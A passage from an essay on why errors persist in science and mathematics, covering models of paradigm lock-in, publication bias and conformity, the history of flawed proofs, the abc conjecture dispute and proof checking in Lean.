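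If power rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold disappears. Even when nearly all the evaluators belong to the other camp, a better-paradigm candidate has a 52% chance of tenure and a worse-paradigm candidate 36%, so the better paradigm wins whatever share of posts it starts with. It also always wins if ε = 0, as Friedman expected, but this may take a long time. Suppose each tenured scientist trains one candidate every five years. With no bias, the better paradigm takes about 220 years to go from 10% of posts to 90% if power is 0.5, and about 73 years if power is 0.7.

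Michaillat warns that where power is low, "even the slightest bias" may bring progress to a halt, but the formula does not quite support this. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, a bias of 10% does no lasting harm, because the threshold is above zero only if ε exceeds about 11%. The slightest bias is dangerous only when the tenure test barely distinguishes the two camps. However, few new theories start with close to 22% of the posts in their field, so any threshold above zero would probably be fatal to most of them. The model also does not explain how a theory wins its first supporters.

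In this model, people favour their own school, whatever it teaches. A false theory survives because it came first, not because people want it to be true. The model therefore supports the claim that weak feedback lets errors last, and it shows how social feedback can protect them, but it gives no reason to expect the surviving errors to be comforting or politically convenient.

### The historical cases

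Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four episodes, including the slow acceptance of Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the sun. Copernicus published it in 1543 and won few converts for almost a century. The breakthrough came after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes showed moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that were hard to fit into Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. We would expect this timing if a rise in power started the change. But it fits Friedman's conjecture just as well, since unbiased astronomers with weak evidence would also have been slow to accept the theory. The paper gives no evidence that astronomers lost posts because their evaluators followed Ptolemy.

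In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued that an economy could have more productive capacity than people were able and willing to pay for. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists dismissed it until the Great Depression and John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. This case fits the model less well. Crocker was an outsider and not a candidate for tenure. Some of Keynes's supporters were established economists who changed their minds, such as Alvin Hansen, who reviewed the *General Theory* unfavourably and later became its best-known American advocate. Economists still argue about Keynes, and their field has weak tests, so whether his paradigm is the better one is a matter of judgment.

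In the two medical cases, good evidence existed but did not affect promotion. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients whom doctors bled in the first four days died 76% more often than those bled later. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett of Edinburgh reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients treated without bleeding, though more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. An influential textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. Surgeons were also slow to give up radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer. Figures published in 1961 showed that patients lived no longer after it than after lesser operations, yet it made up 86% of breast cancer surgery in 1968. In 1981 a randomized trial confirmed the 1961 result.

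Physicians promoted trainees who could carry out the existing treatments well, which fits the model's definition of low power. It is less clear whether homophily kept the treatments going, because doctors said they distrusted other people's statistics and relied on their own experience, which is a reason to ignore evidence whoever presents it. The 2017 version also includes a detail missing from the later paper: bloodletting declined greatly during the nineteenth century because doctors accepted new theories of what causes disease, even though they never adopted the stronger test.

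### Do scientists ever change their minds?

The assumption that scientists never switch comes from Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Akerlof and Michaillat offer no evidence for it beyond Kuhn's account. They cite a study in which newcomers publish more in a field after one of its stars dies, but only as a pattern that homophily could explain. Their 2017 version also describes how chemists abandoned the belief that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, after Antoine Lavoisier showed by precise weighing that these materials combine with oxygen from the air. According to Kuhn, few of Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to accept that his theory fitted the evidence better. That is much too fast for deaths to explain, so most of them must have changed their minds. *Persistence Paradox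 in Dynamic Science* (2025), on the rise of deep learning, argues that resistance often depends more on established researchers' position and influence than on their age.

In 2017, Akerlof and Michaillat relaxed the assumption of perfect loyalty by letting some students defect to the other paradigm. If defections are frequent enough and the tenure test favours the better paradigm at all, that paradigm eventually gains a majority, whatever its starting share. In their worked example, one defector for every hundred loyal students in both camps is enough to remove the trap, although the change takes many centuries. With three per hundred, a better paradigm that starts with no posts has a majority after about 200 years. The permanent trap therefore depends heavily on perfect loyalty. Without it, bias mainly causes a very long delay, which is closer to what Friedman thought.

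Universities could test the model's central assumption, homophily, wherever evaluators are assigned by lot. If homophily matters, candidates with equally good research should do better when their evaluator comes from their own school. Such a difference would not prove favouritism. The economist Matt Clancy points out that reviewers may undervalue a new method just because nobody trained them in it. The model also implies that two countries with the same evidence could settle on different theories if they began with different shares of supporters.

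### How unpublished results create false facts

Published papers can mislead a field even if nobody favours a school. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled a group of researchers who repeatedly test a single claim. To represent publication bias, the model has journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs correctly after each paper, except that they don't know about the missing results. Once they are nearly certain either way, they accept the claim as a fact or reject it, and testing stops.

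Suppose scientists test a false claim 1,000 times. Each test has a 5% chance of a positive result, and would have a 60% chance if the claim were true. Then 50 tests come out positive and 950 negative. If journals publish every positive result and a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% against 5%), so each positive paper multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 12. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a true claim also produces one 40% of the time, so each negative paper multiplies the odds by 0.42 (40% against 95%). One positive paper and two negative ones therefore roughly double the odds, and readers become more confident in the false claim even though most of the papers they read are negative.

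With these error rates and a strict standard for accepting facts, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Some real literatures fall below that threshold. In a review they cite of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another five were published as though they had been positive.

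Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. If published papers on average support the wrong answer, reading more of them only makes readers more confident in it. In one model, when tests had a 25% false positive rate and journals published fewer than about 30% of negative results, requiring more evidence led to more false claims being accepted as fact. P-hacking makes the problem worse by raising the false positive rate above what readers assume. If they assume 5% and the real rate is 25%, some false claims are accepted as fact even when journals publish every result.

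In Nissen and colleagues' model, far fewer false claims become accepted as fact when negative results get easier to publish as belief in a claim grows. Many fields seem to work this way. A negative result is more interesting when everybody believes the claim, so journals may become more willing to print it. For example, a popular hypothesis in evolutionary ecology was that symmetrical animals are more attractive and mate more. The first papers all reported strong associations, but later ones increasingly found none. Nissen and colleagues add that a false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with other facts, which forces researchers to re-examine it. That should happen sooner in a field like mathematics, where results build directly on one another, than in one where most findings stand alone.

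True claims nearly always became facts in this model, and what researchers believed at the start usually made little difference. Errors accumulated even though no one wanted a particular answer, only positive results in general. Researchers can test the model by using registers of planned studies to see how many negative results are never published. Fields that publish fewer negative results should have more accepted facts that fail when someone runs a large new study.

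### Going along with colleagues

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, made student doctors at his clinic wash their hands before treating women in childbirth. The clinic's death rate from childbed fever, which had been about 10%, fell sharply, but his colleagues still rejected the practice. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) suggests that this was partly because doctors wanted to act like one another, and models the effects of such a desire.

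Each round, every scientist in the model chooses between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds 55% of the time in the main example. The scientists don't know these rates. They try their chosen action several times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. They choose the action with the higher total of expected success rate plus a reward for conformity. The reward is k times the number of connected colleagues who chose that action in the last round, minus k times the number who chose the other.

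The size of k affects whether evidence can outweigh conformity. Suppose seven of a scientist's nine colleagues use A and two use B. If k is 0.1, conformity adds 0.5 to A and subtracts 0.5 from B, a gap of 1. Success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so no evidence could persuade this scientist to use B. If k is 0.0005, the gap is only 0.005, a tenth of the real difference between the actions' success rates.

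Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model on random networks of ten scientists. With k at 0.0005, the whole group ended up using the better action in 96% of runs. With k at 0.1, this fell to 55%. Some scientists privately knew that B was better but used A anyway, so they never produced the results that might have convinced the others. In networks made of two tightly connected groups joined by a single link, strong conformity often left one group using A and the other using B permanently.

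Conformity did more harm when groups had more than two options. With five actions to choose from, groups with strong conformity found the best one only 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% without conformity. Limiting a model to two theories may therefore make a field look safer than it is. Astronomy, for example, had more than two competing theories. Galileo's observations of Venus counted against Ptolemy's system, but they fitted Copernicus's and Tycho Brahe's equally well. In Tycho's system, the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth.

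Conformity did less damage when one action was clearly better, as we would expect from the thesis about feedback. Weatherall and O'Connor also cite experiments in which people conformed less when they believed the task was important and could earn money for correct answers. But on hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more. High stakes may therefore help only where the evidence is clear enough for people to trust their own judgment.

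The authors warn that many of their detailed results change with the model's settings, though conformity does harm under nearly all of them. One exception is a group in which everyone is connected and people occasionally ignore their colleagues and try the method they think is best. Conformity could help such a group by stopping it from settling on a method too early. One could test the model in a real field by asking researchers anonymously which method they think is best and comparing their answers with the methods they use. Their answers should differ most from their practice in close-knit groups and where the methods perform almost equally well.

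### Newer models

Two models from 2026 let scientists switch theories freely. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated chemists who each divide their confidence between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. When the evidence changed from materials losing weight as they burned to materials gaining it, the whole community moved to oxygen after a delay. In another experiment, sixteen chemists started with equal confidence in the two theories. Eight saw only how much gas a burning material absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well, and the other eight saw only its change in weight. When the chemists told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to prefer phlogiston and the weight group came to prefer oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to prefer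 oxygen.

Other people's opinions corrected the gas group in this model, whereas colleagues' choices misled people in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. The difference is that the simulated chemists' beliefs depended on evidence, and they always reported those beliefs truthfully. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that their agents never report selectively or let other motives affect their beliefs. They also gave the agents both theories in advance, so no agent had to come up with the oxygen theory.

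In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) went further by letting each simulated scientist build a theory from scratch. The scientists ran experiments, fitted a small neural network to the data and copied parts of other scientists' networks. They could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also compare it with the true pattern. Across 2,301 simulations, when communities strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful, their worst theories were better than those of other communities, but their best theories were worse. Copying removed the failures but also made the theories more alike, so the community was less likely to find a very good one.

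The simulated scientists overrated their own theories even when they copied nobody, and social learning increased their overconfidence. The gap between how good a theory looked and how good it was grew steeply as the problem became more complex. This supports the rival explanation for differences between fields, that some subjects are harder, because complexity alone produced overconfidence in simulations without careers or favoured schools.

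Journals can narrow a field in a similar way. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) includes a simulation of 100 scientists in which accepted papers come to cluster around the tastes of those who submit most. This result is not surprising, because the model gives reviewers' tastes much more weight than a paper's quality. Reducing contact between scientists is also only one possible way to stop a community from settling too early. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five, including larger communities and different ways of learning.

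### People who use the results

In all of these models, people outside the field have no influence. Real fields often have users, such as engineers, patients or companies, who can notice that a theory doesn't work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) says that its own model, in which claims are hard to check, would be wrong or incomplete if a field stayed close to the truth under those conditions. It lists test sites run by industry as one possible reason a field might do so.

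But users correct a field only when they can tell that its advice has failed. The same paper describes wireless communications, an engineering field with billions of users, as one where simulation can replace real-world testing, because testing a new protocol at scale needs expensive equipment and real conditions vary so much. Nineteenth-century medicine had users too, but a family who lost someone to pneumonia could not know whether the patient would have lived without bleeding.

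Researchers could test whether outside users help a field abandon failed ideas by comparing branches of one discipline that have similar training and career rules. Some economists design auctions for governments, which soon find out how much money they raised and whether the bidders colluded. Others explain past recessions, which no client can rerun to test the explanation. If outside users matter, the auction designers should abandon failed ideas sooner.

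## How mathematicians find errors in proofs

Mathematicians get feedback from reality, even though most pure mathematics has no outside users who would notice a mistake and no experiment can test a theorem about prime numbers. A reader may find a step that fails. Two published theorems may contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. If a statement is about particular numbers or shapes, anyone can work out cases and look for an exception.

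Mathematicians can't check every result they use, just as physicists can't repeat every experiment. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

### What calculation can settle

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a sum of fifth powers can equal another fifth power only if it has at least five terms, a sum of fourth powers only if it has at least four, and so on. Nobody could prove or refute this for almost two centuries. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin searched by computer and found that

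27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, and the left side has only four terms, so Euler's conjecture is false. Anyone can check the arithmetic with pencil and paper.

A search that finds no exception is much weaker evidence. In 1897 Franz Mertens studied a running total in which each whole number contributes 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it, +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, and −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them (the number 1 counts as +1). The first ten numbers contribute 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = −1. Mertens conjectured that for any n above 1, the total after n numbers lies strictly between −√n and √n. He checked this up to 10,000, and later calculations went into the billions. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false without finding a number where it fails. Later researchers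 checked every number up to 10¹⁶ and still found no exception. Almost any scientist would be satisfied by that many successes, but mathematicians have learned from cases like this to ask for a proof.

Some exceptions are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, other polynomials can reverse such a map if a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample on 19 July 2026. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified it by the next morning. Mathematicians can check such a counterexample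 with algebra alone, by calculating the determinant and then showing that the map cannot be reversed, for example because it sends two points to the same place.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has checked a random sample of published proofs. The best-known estimate, that a third of papers contain an error, comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport (2019) explains in *Errors in Proofs* that he took it from reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley. Bergman read the papers carefully for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews papers after publication, and found many mistakes.

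Lamport judged that 17 of Bergman's first 51 reviews reported an error, which he defined as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This definition excludes typing mistakes, but it required Lamport to judge what each author believed. A result itself was wrong in only eight of the 17 papers, and two of those eight had relied on other faulty papers in the same set. Bergman eventually wrote 84 reviews, of which 28 (a third) reported errors and 11 (13%) reported wrong results. Lamport had told audiences for years that a third of papers contained false theorems, and he wrote the page to correct that claim.

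These papers were the ones Bergman had reviewed, all in his own area of expertise. Lamport sees no reason to expect other areas to be very different, but he has no data from them. Bergman may also have missed some errors. Lamport takes comfort from having counted 17 twice, about 25 years apart. But the second time, he put a borderline case in the "no error" group to get the same number, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. He asks others to classify the reviews independently.

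The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of errors in published proofs because he thinks lists of old examples give the false impression that the problem has disappeared. The table shows four cases from Bernstein's *Proof errors*.

| Published claim | Error made public | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan-Erik Roos, 1961, on abelian categories | 2002 | 41 years | A counterexample, after many people had used the theorem |
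| Baker, 1970, on functions of a complex variable | 2018 | 48 years | A counterexample, and a list of later papers with the same flaw |
| Semyon Alesker, 1999, in *Annals of Mathematics* | 2007 | 8 years | A retraction that left the theorem's truth unknown |
| Phillip Rogaway, 2004, on the security of an encryption method | 2018 | 14 years | Practical attacks on what was by then an international standard |

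Bernstein's newest entry, from October 2026, is a paper by the company Axiom Math with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages. A false claim in this literature does not by itself make the classification false. We cannot infer from a list of known errors how common errors are or how long they typically last, but the list does show that an error in mathematics can go uncorrected for forty years. Feedback in mathematics is usually decisive, though it may come very late, which counts against any simple version of the claim that strong feedback removes errors quickly.

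### Why flawed proofs often have true conclusions

In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern Branwen (2012) collected stories about mathematical mistakes and found that the proofs were often wrong but the theorems were usually right. In psychology, by contrast, better methods often show that a reported effect was much too large or in the wrong direction. Branwen quotes Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, as saying that most new results in the papers were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Another story comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. German publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct David Hilbert's papers before reprinting them. Over three years, she repaired every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

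Branwen admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Lamport's count supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because Bergman reported no wrong result in 17 of the 28 faulty papers. Some of those 17 may still contain false theorems, because a reader can find a gap in a proof without knowing whether the theorem is true.

One likely reason for the pattern is that mathematicians seldom try to prove a statement until they have other reasons to believe it. They have worked through examples, seen that it fits with known theorems, or noticed that a similar statement is true elsewhere. If the proof turns out to have a gap, those other reasons remain. By contrast, a psychologist who finds a surprising effect by trying many analyses may have no other evidence for it. Branwen suggests that mathematicians also have a well-trained sense of which statements are elegant enough to be true, but admits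 not knowing why this is so.

Selection could produce the same pattern. Authors and referees have a good chance of catching a false theorem before publication because it has counterexamples. If the theorem is true but its proof is flawed, there is no counterexample to find, so someone has to spot the bad step by reading the proof. Most published errors would then be in proofs of true theorems, even if mathematicians' first guesses were no better than anyone else's.

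Good judgment also fails sometimes. Branwen quotes an account of repeated false proofs of the Jacobian conjecture for two variables. Three were by one author, and the eminent mathematician Claude Chevalley accepted another as correct in a review. The general conjecture, for any number of variables, turned out to be false.

### Proofs that people trusted

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest of the map and put it back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours, say red and green, along a connected chain of red and green countries.

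Kempe's method of swapping colours works when the country still to be coloured has four neighbours. When it has five, he sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that swaps that were safe separately were also safe together. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which the two swaps interfere and leave two neighbours with the same colour. The map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem. Kempe accepted the error and said he could not repair it. Heawood used the rest of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on Kempe's idea to prove the four-colour theorem with a computer.

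Readers had paid attention to the proof during those eleven years. In a note published alongside it, William Story dealt with some cases Kempe had neglected, but he missed the serious mistake. The argument was short and clear, and its conclusion agreed with every map that anyone had tried, so readers had little reason to suspect the step that failed.

The problem was more general in the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose members increasingly argued from geometric intuition about a typical case and accepted theorems because a leading figure had announced them. From the 1890s Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi classified surfaces defined by polynomial equations, and much of their work was correct. But Severi, who had great influence over Italian academic posts in the Fascist period, did not accept that his arguments were inadequate. In 1946 he published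 a supposed proof that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are sharp points like the one where two cones meet tip to tip. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65.

Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome and moved to the United States, helped rebuild algebraic geometry on algebra from the 1930s. The Italian geometers were studying the same surfaces, so the subject alone cannot explain their errors. They had let their standard for an acceptable argument become so loose that a critic could no longer show that a particular line broke a rule everyone accepted. When that happens, mathematicians get much weaker feedback from reality, and a leader's authority can protect a false theorem.

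Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In a 2014 essay he described finding a mistake in his own work. Around 1999 he was lecturing on one of his papers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky then discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and built on it without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications. He concluded, in a passage that Bernstein quotes, that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it is "hard to check and looks similar to arguments known to be correct".

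Voevodsky described a second mistake that lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the main theorem of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. They had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky wanted to know the truth, and later turned to computer checking to find it, but he rejected Simpson's correct refutation for fifteen years, until 2013. Simpson had shown that the theorem was false without identifying the wrong step in the proof, and a mathematical error is usually hard to deny because someone can point to that step.

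### What proofs are for

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that failed proofs are one of the main ways mathematicians learn. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) he traces the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra, or solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians protected the formula by declaring that such a "monster" was not a real polyhedron. This saved the claim by changing something else, much like the excuses that worried Duhem and Quine.

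Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof fails for the hollow cube. In the standard proof, mathematicians remove a face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Mathematicians can then add to the theorem the condition that the surface can be stretched flat in this way, and so learn more about when the formula is true. But his example comes from a time when nobody had fixed the definition of a polyhedron, and in most modern work the definitions come first.

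William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians mainly want understanding, and that their results are reliable more because people think critically about the ideas than because anyone checks formal steps. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he explained so little of the background that other people began to leave the field. He later put much more effort into sharing his ways of thinking. Thurston thought that a proof nobody else can follow fails to serve an important part of its purpose, even if every line is correct. But critical thinking about ideas doesn't always catch errors, since Kempe's readers understood his idea and still missed his mistake.

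In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli distinguishes whether an argument is a proof from whether people are justified in believing it. She calls an argument a "simil-proof" if competent people can share and check it, some of them have checked and accepted it, and it meets the standards of its field. A simil-proof may still contain a mistake. On this view, someone who believed the four-colour theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's argument was justified, even though the argument was wrong. Agreement among mathematicians is therefore good evidence that an argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee it, and it is much weaker evidence if others cannot share the argument.

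### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is not larger than d, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states the conjecture as the claim that, for every ε above zero, only finitely many such triples have c greater than d^(1+ε).

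In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They use his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and fill more than 700 pages in print. In November, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician by training, wrote that the papers were not yet a proof, because Mochizuki had to convince other mathematicians and they had no duty to decipher his work.

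*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified explanation in which two copies of a number system are joined by the map that raises every number to the power N. This map respects multiplication but not addition, since (xy)^N = x^N·y^N but (x + y)^N is generally not x^N + y^N. It also multiplies a number's height, the logarithm of its size, by N. Mochizuki says that an elaborate algorithm can rebuild enough of the lost structure to compare the two copies, and that the height is almost unchanged. If so, N times a height h is at most h plus some constant C, so h is at most C/(N − 1). With N = 5 and C = 8, for example, no height could exceed 2. A limit of this kind, applied to curves built from a, b and c, would give the abc conjecture. In the third paper, Theorem 3.11 describes the algorithm's output and Corollary 3.12 makes the comparison.

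Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018 and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap they could not see how to fill. They simplified the theory by treating identical copies of an object as the same object, then tracked how the heights in each copy correspond. They argued that the inequality gives no useful information if one keeps track of the scale in every copy, and that the argument appears to work only if one loses track of it. In the same way, comparing only the numbers 3 and 5 would make 3 metres seem shorter than 5 feet.

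Mochizuki replies that the copies have to stay distinct. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) objects that Scholze and Stix never precisely stated, let alone proved, how their simplified version relates to his theory. He says they wrote only that they were confident the missing details would not matter, and then refused his offers of further discussion. Refuting a simplified argument refutes the original only if the simplification is fair, but mathematicians have to justify each step of their proofs when experts question it. According to *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (Woit, 2021), Scholze repeatedly asked for a specific diagram that should exist if Mochizuki were right, and nobody produced it.

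James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the objection. In a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), he compares giving the copies separate labels to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on different computers, so that neither reports an error. Mochizuki calls Boyd's account of the theory false and irresponsible.

The journal of Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto published the papers in March 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, but a special committee handled the papers without him. Woit argued that an independent journal should have refereed them, and suggested that the referees might have feared that rejecting the proof would hurt their careers. He gave no evidence of such pressure, and the referees are anonymous. But the committee members' names are public, and Woit asked them to explain why they thought Scholze and Stix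 were wrong. Publication gave Mochizuki social feedback in his favour without giving other mathematicians a reason to change their minds.

The majority can also be wrong. A commenter on Woit's post recalls Kurt Heegner, who published a solution to an old problem of Gauss's in 1952. Other number theorists thought it was flawed until the late 1960s, when Bryan Birch and Harold Stark showed that it was essentially correct. However, Birch and Stark could explain Heegner's argument to other experts, which Mochizuki's supporters have not managed to do for the disputed point.

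In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Kirti Joshi (2025) of the University of Arizona rejects both sides. He says that Mochizuki's proof needs many distinct versions of arithmetic but never properly establishes that they exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist. Joshi believes his own papers construct these versions, partly with tools Scholze developed, and so complete the proof. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi, and every expert Woit asked was pessimistic.

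Mathematicians usually settle such questions much faster than they have in the abc dispute. Another commenter on Woit's 2025 post had pointed out eight to ten serious errors in colleagues' papers over a decade. The authors typically resisted for a few days, agreed that there was a gap, spent a couple of months trying to repair it and then withdrew the claim.

### Attempts to formalize Mochizuki's argument

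Each side accuses the other of relying on authority. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, regardless of who wrote it. In July 2025 five mathematicians organized a conference in Tokyo on formalizing anabelian geometry, the field behind IUT, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *Anabelian Geometry and its Computer Formalization* (2025). The same five lead Project LANA, which began preparing in 2023 and which ZEN University announced in March 2026 in *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). They include Yuichiro Hoshi, who works with Mochizuki in Kyoto, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led an earlier project that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean.

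LANA published an interim report on 17 July 2026. According to ZEN University's summary, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still find the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 unclear. In particular, the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs is matched with its input. The project does not rule out a gap, but it has suspended judgment because its members may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. LANA's leaders include a close colleague of Mochizuki's, yet after more than two years of work the group had trouble at the same step as Scholze and Stix.

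Mochizuki has a separate Lean project with Hoshi and others. In April 2026 he divided it into five stages, beginning with the disputed step, and reported that his group was early in the first stage. They had outlined the last part of that step in code, but the outline was not ready for release. He says the logic is simple and that he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it.

Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's 2025 post, explains why formalization might settle the dispute in only one direction. If Mochizuki's proof is correct, someone who understands it and knows Lean can eventually produce a checked proof of the abc conjecture. If it has a gap, formalization cannot establish that, because Mochizuki can always say that the people who failed to formalize the proof did not understand it. Only a formal disproof of abc would force him to give up, and hardly anyone expects one. Chow is right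 that a failed formalization cannot force Mochizuki to concede, but it can still identify the sentence that needs explaining, as LANA's did.

A proof of the abc conjecture may also come from elsewhere. In December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, making heavy use of Claude, had obtained many results in number theory, including the abc conjecture in a more general setting. Hunt (2026) reported in *Levent Alpöge* on 8 December that the release consisted of 41 Lean files that state theorems but have placeholders instead of proofs. If the missing proofs appear and Lean accepts them, mathematicians will know that the conjecture is true, but they will still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

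## What computer checking of proofs settles

A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. It would have rejected the faulty step in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. But someone still has to translate the theorem into the program's language, and the program cannot check whether the translation is right.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician who uses Lean first writes the theorem in its formal language, in which every term has an exact definition, and then writes the proof in the same language. This is a complete example:

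`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement. In words, if p and q are any two propositions and h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The proof comes after `:=`. A proof of "q and p" is a pair, with a proof of q first and a proof of p second. Here `h.right` is the proof of q contained in h, and `h.left` is the proof of p. If the two were in the opposite order, Lean would reject the line and mark the place, because there would be a proof of p where a proof of q is required.

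Lean's kernel makes this comparison. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Mathematicians write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for the detailed steps. A tactic must produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the system as a whole, according to Lean's reference manual.

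Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One of its three standard axioms makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to choose an element from any nonempty collection. When objects are sorted into groups, the third puts equivalent objects in the same group. Users can add other axioms, but according to Lean's documentation, the program cannot check whether these are consistent, and a bad one can make false statements provable. A short command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any use of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

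A referee of an ordinary paper judges whether each step follows, whether the definitions are right and whether the result is interesting. Lean takes over only the checking of steps, which is where Kempe's and Voevodsky's readers failed. In the workflow of *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research on economics and computation, people check that the definitions and theorems mean what the researchers intended, but nobody has to read the proof code, even if it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines.

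Until recently, writing a formal proof that a computer could check was too much work for most theorems. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science. A commenter puts it at around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. The famous early projects needed teams of volunteers, but AI systems can now write the code.

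### Fermat's Last Theorem

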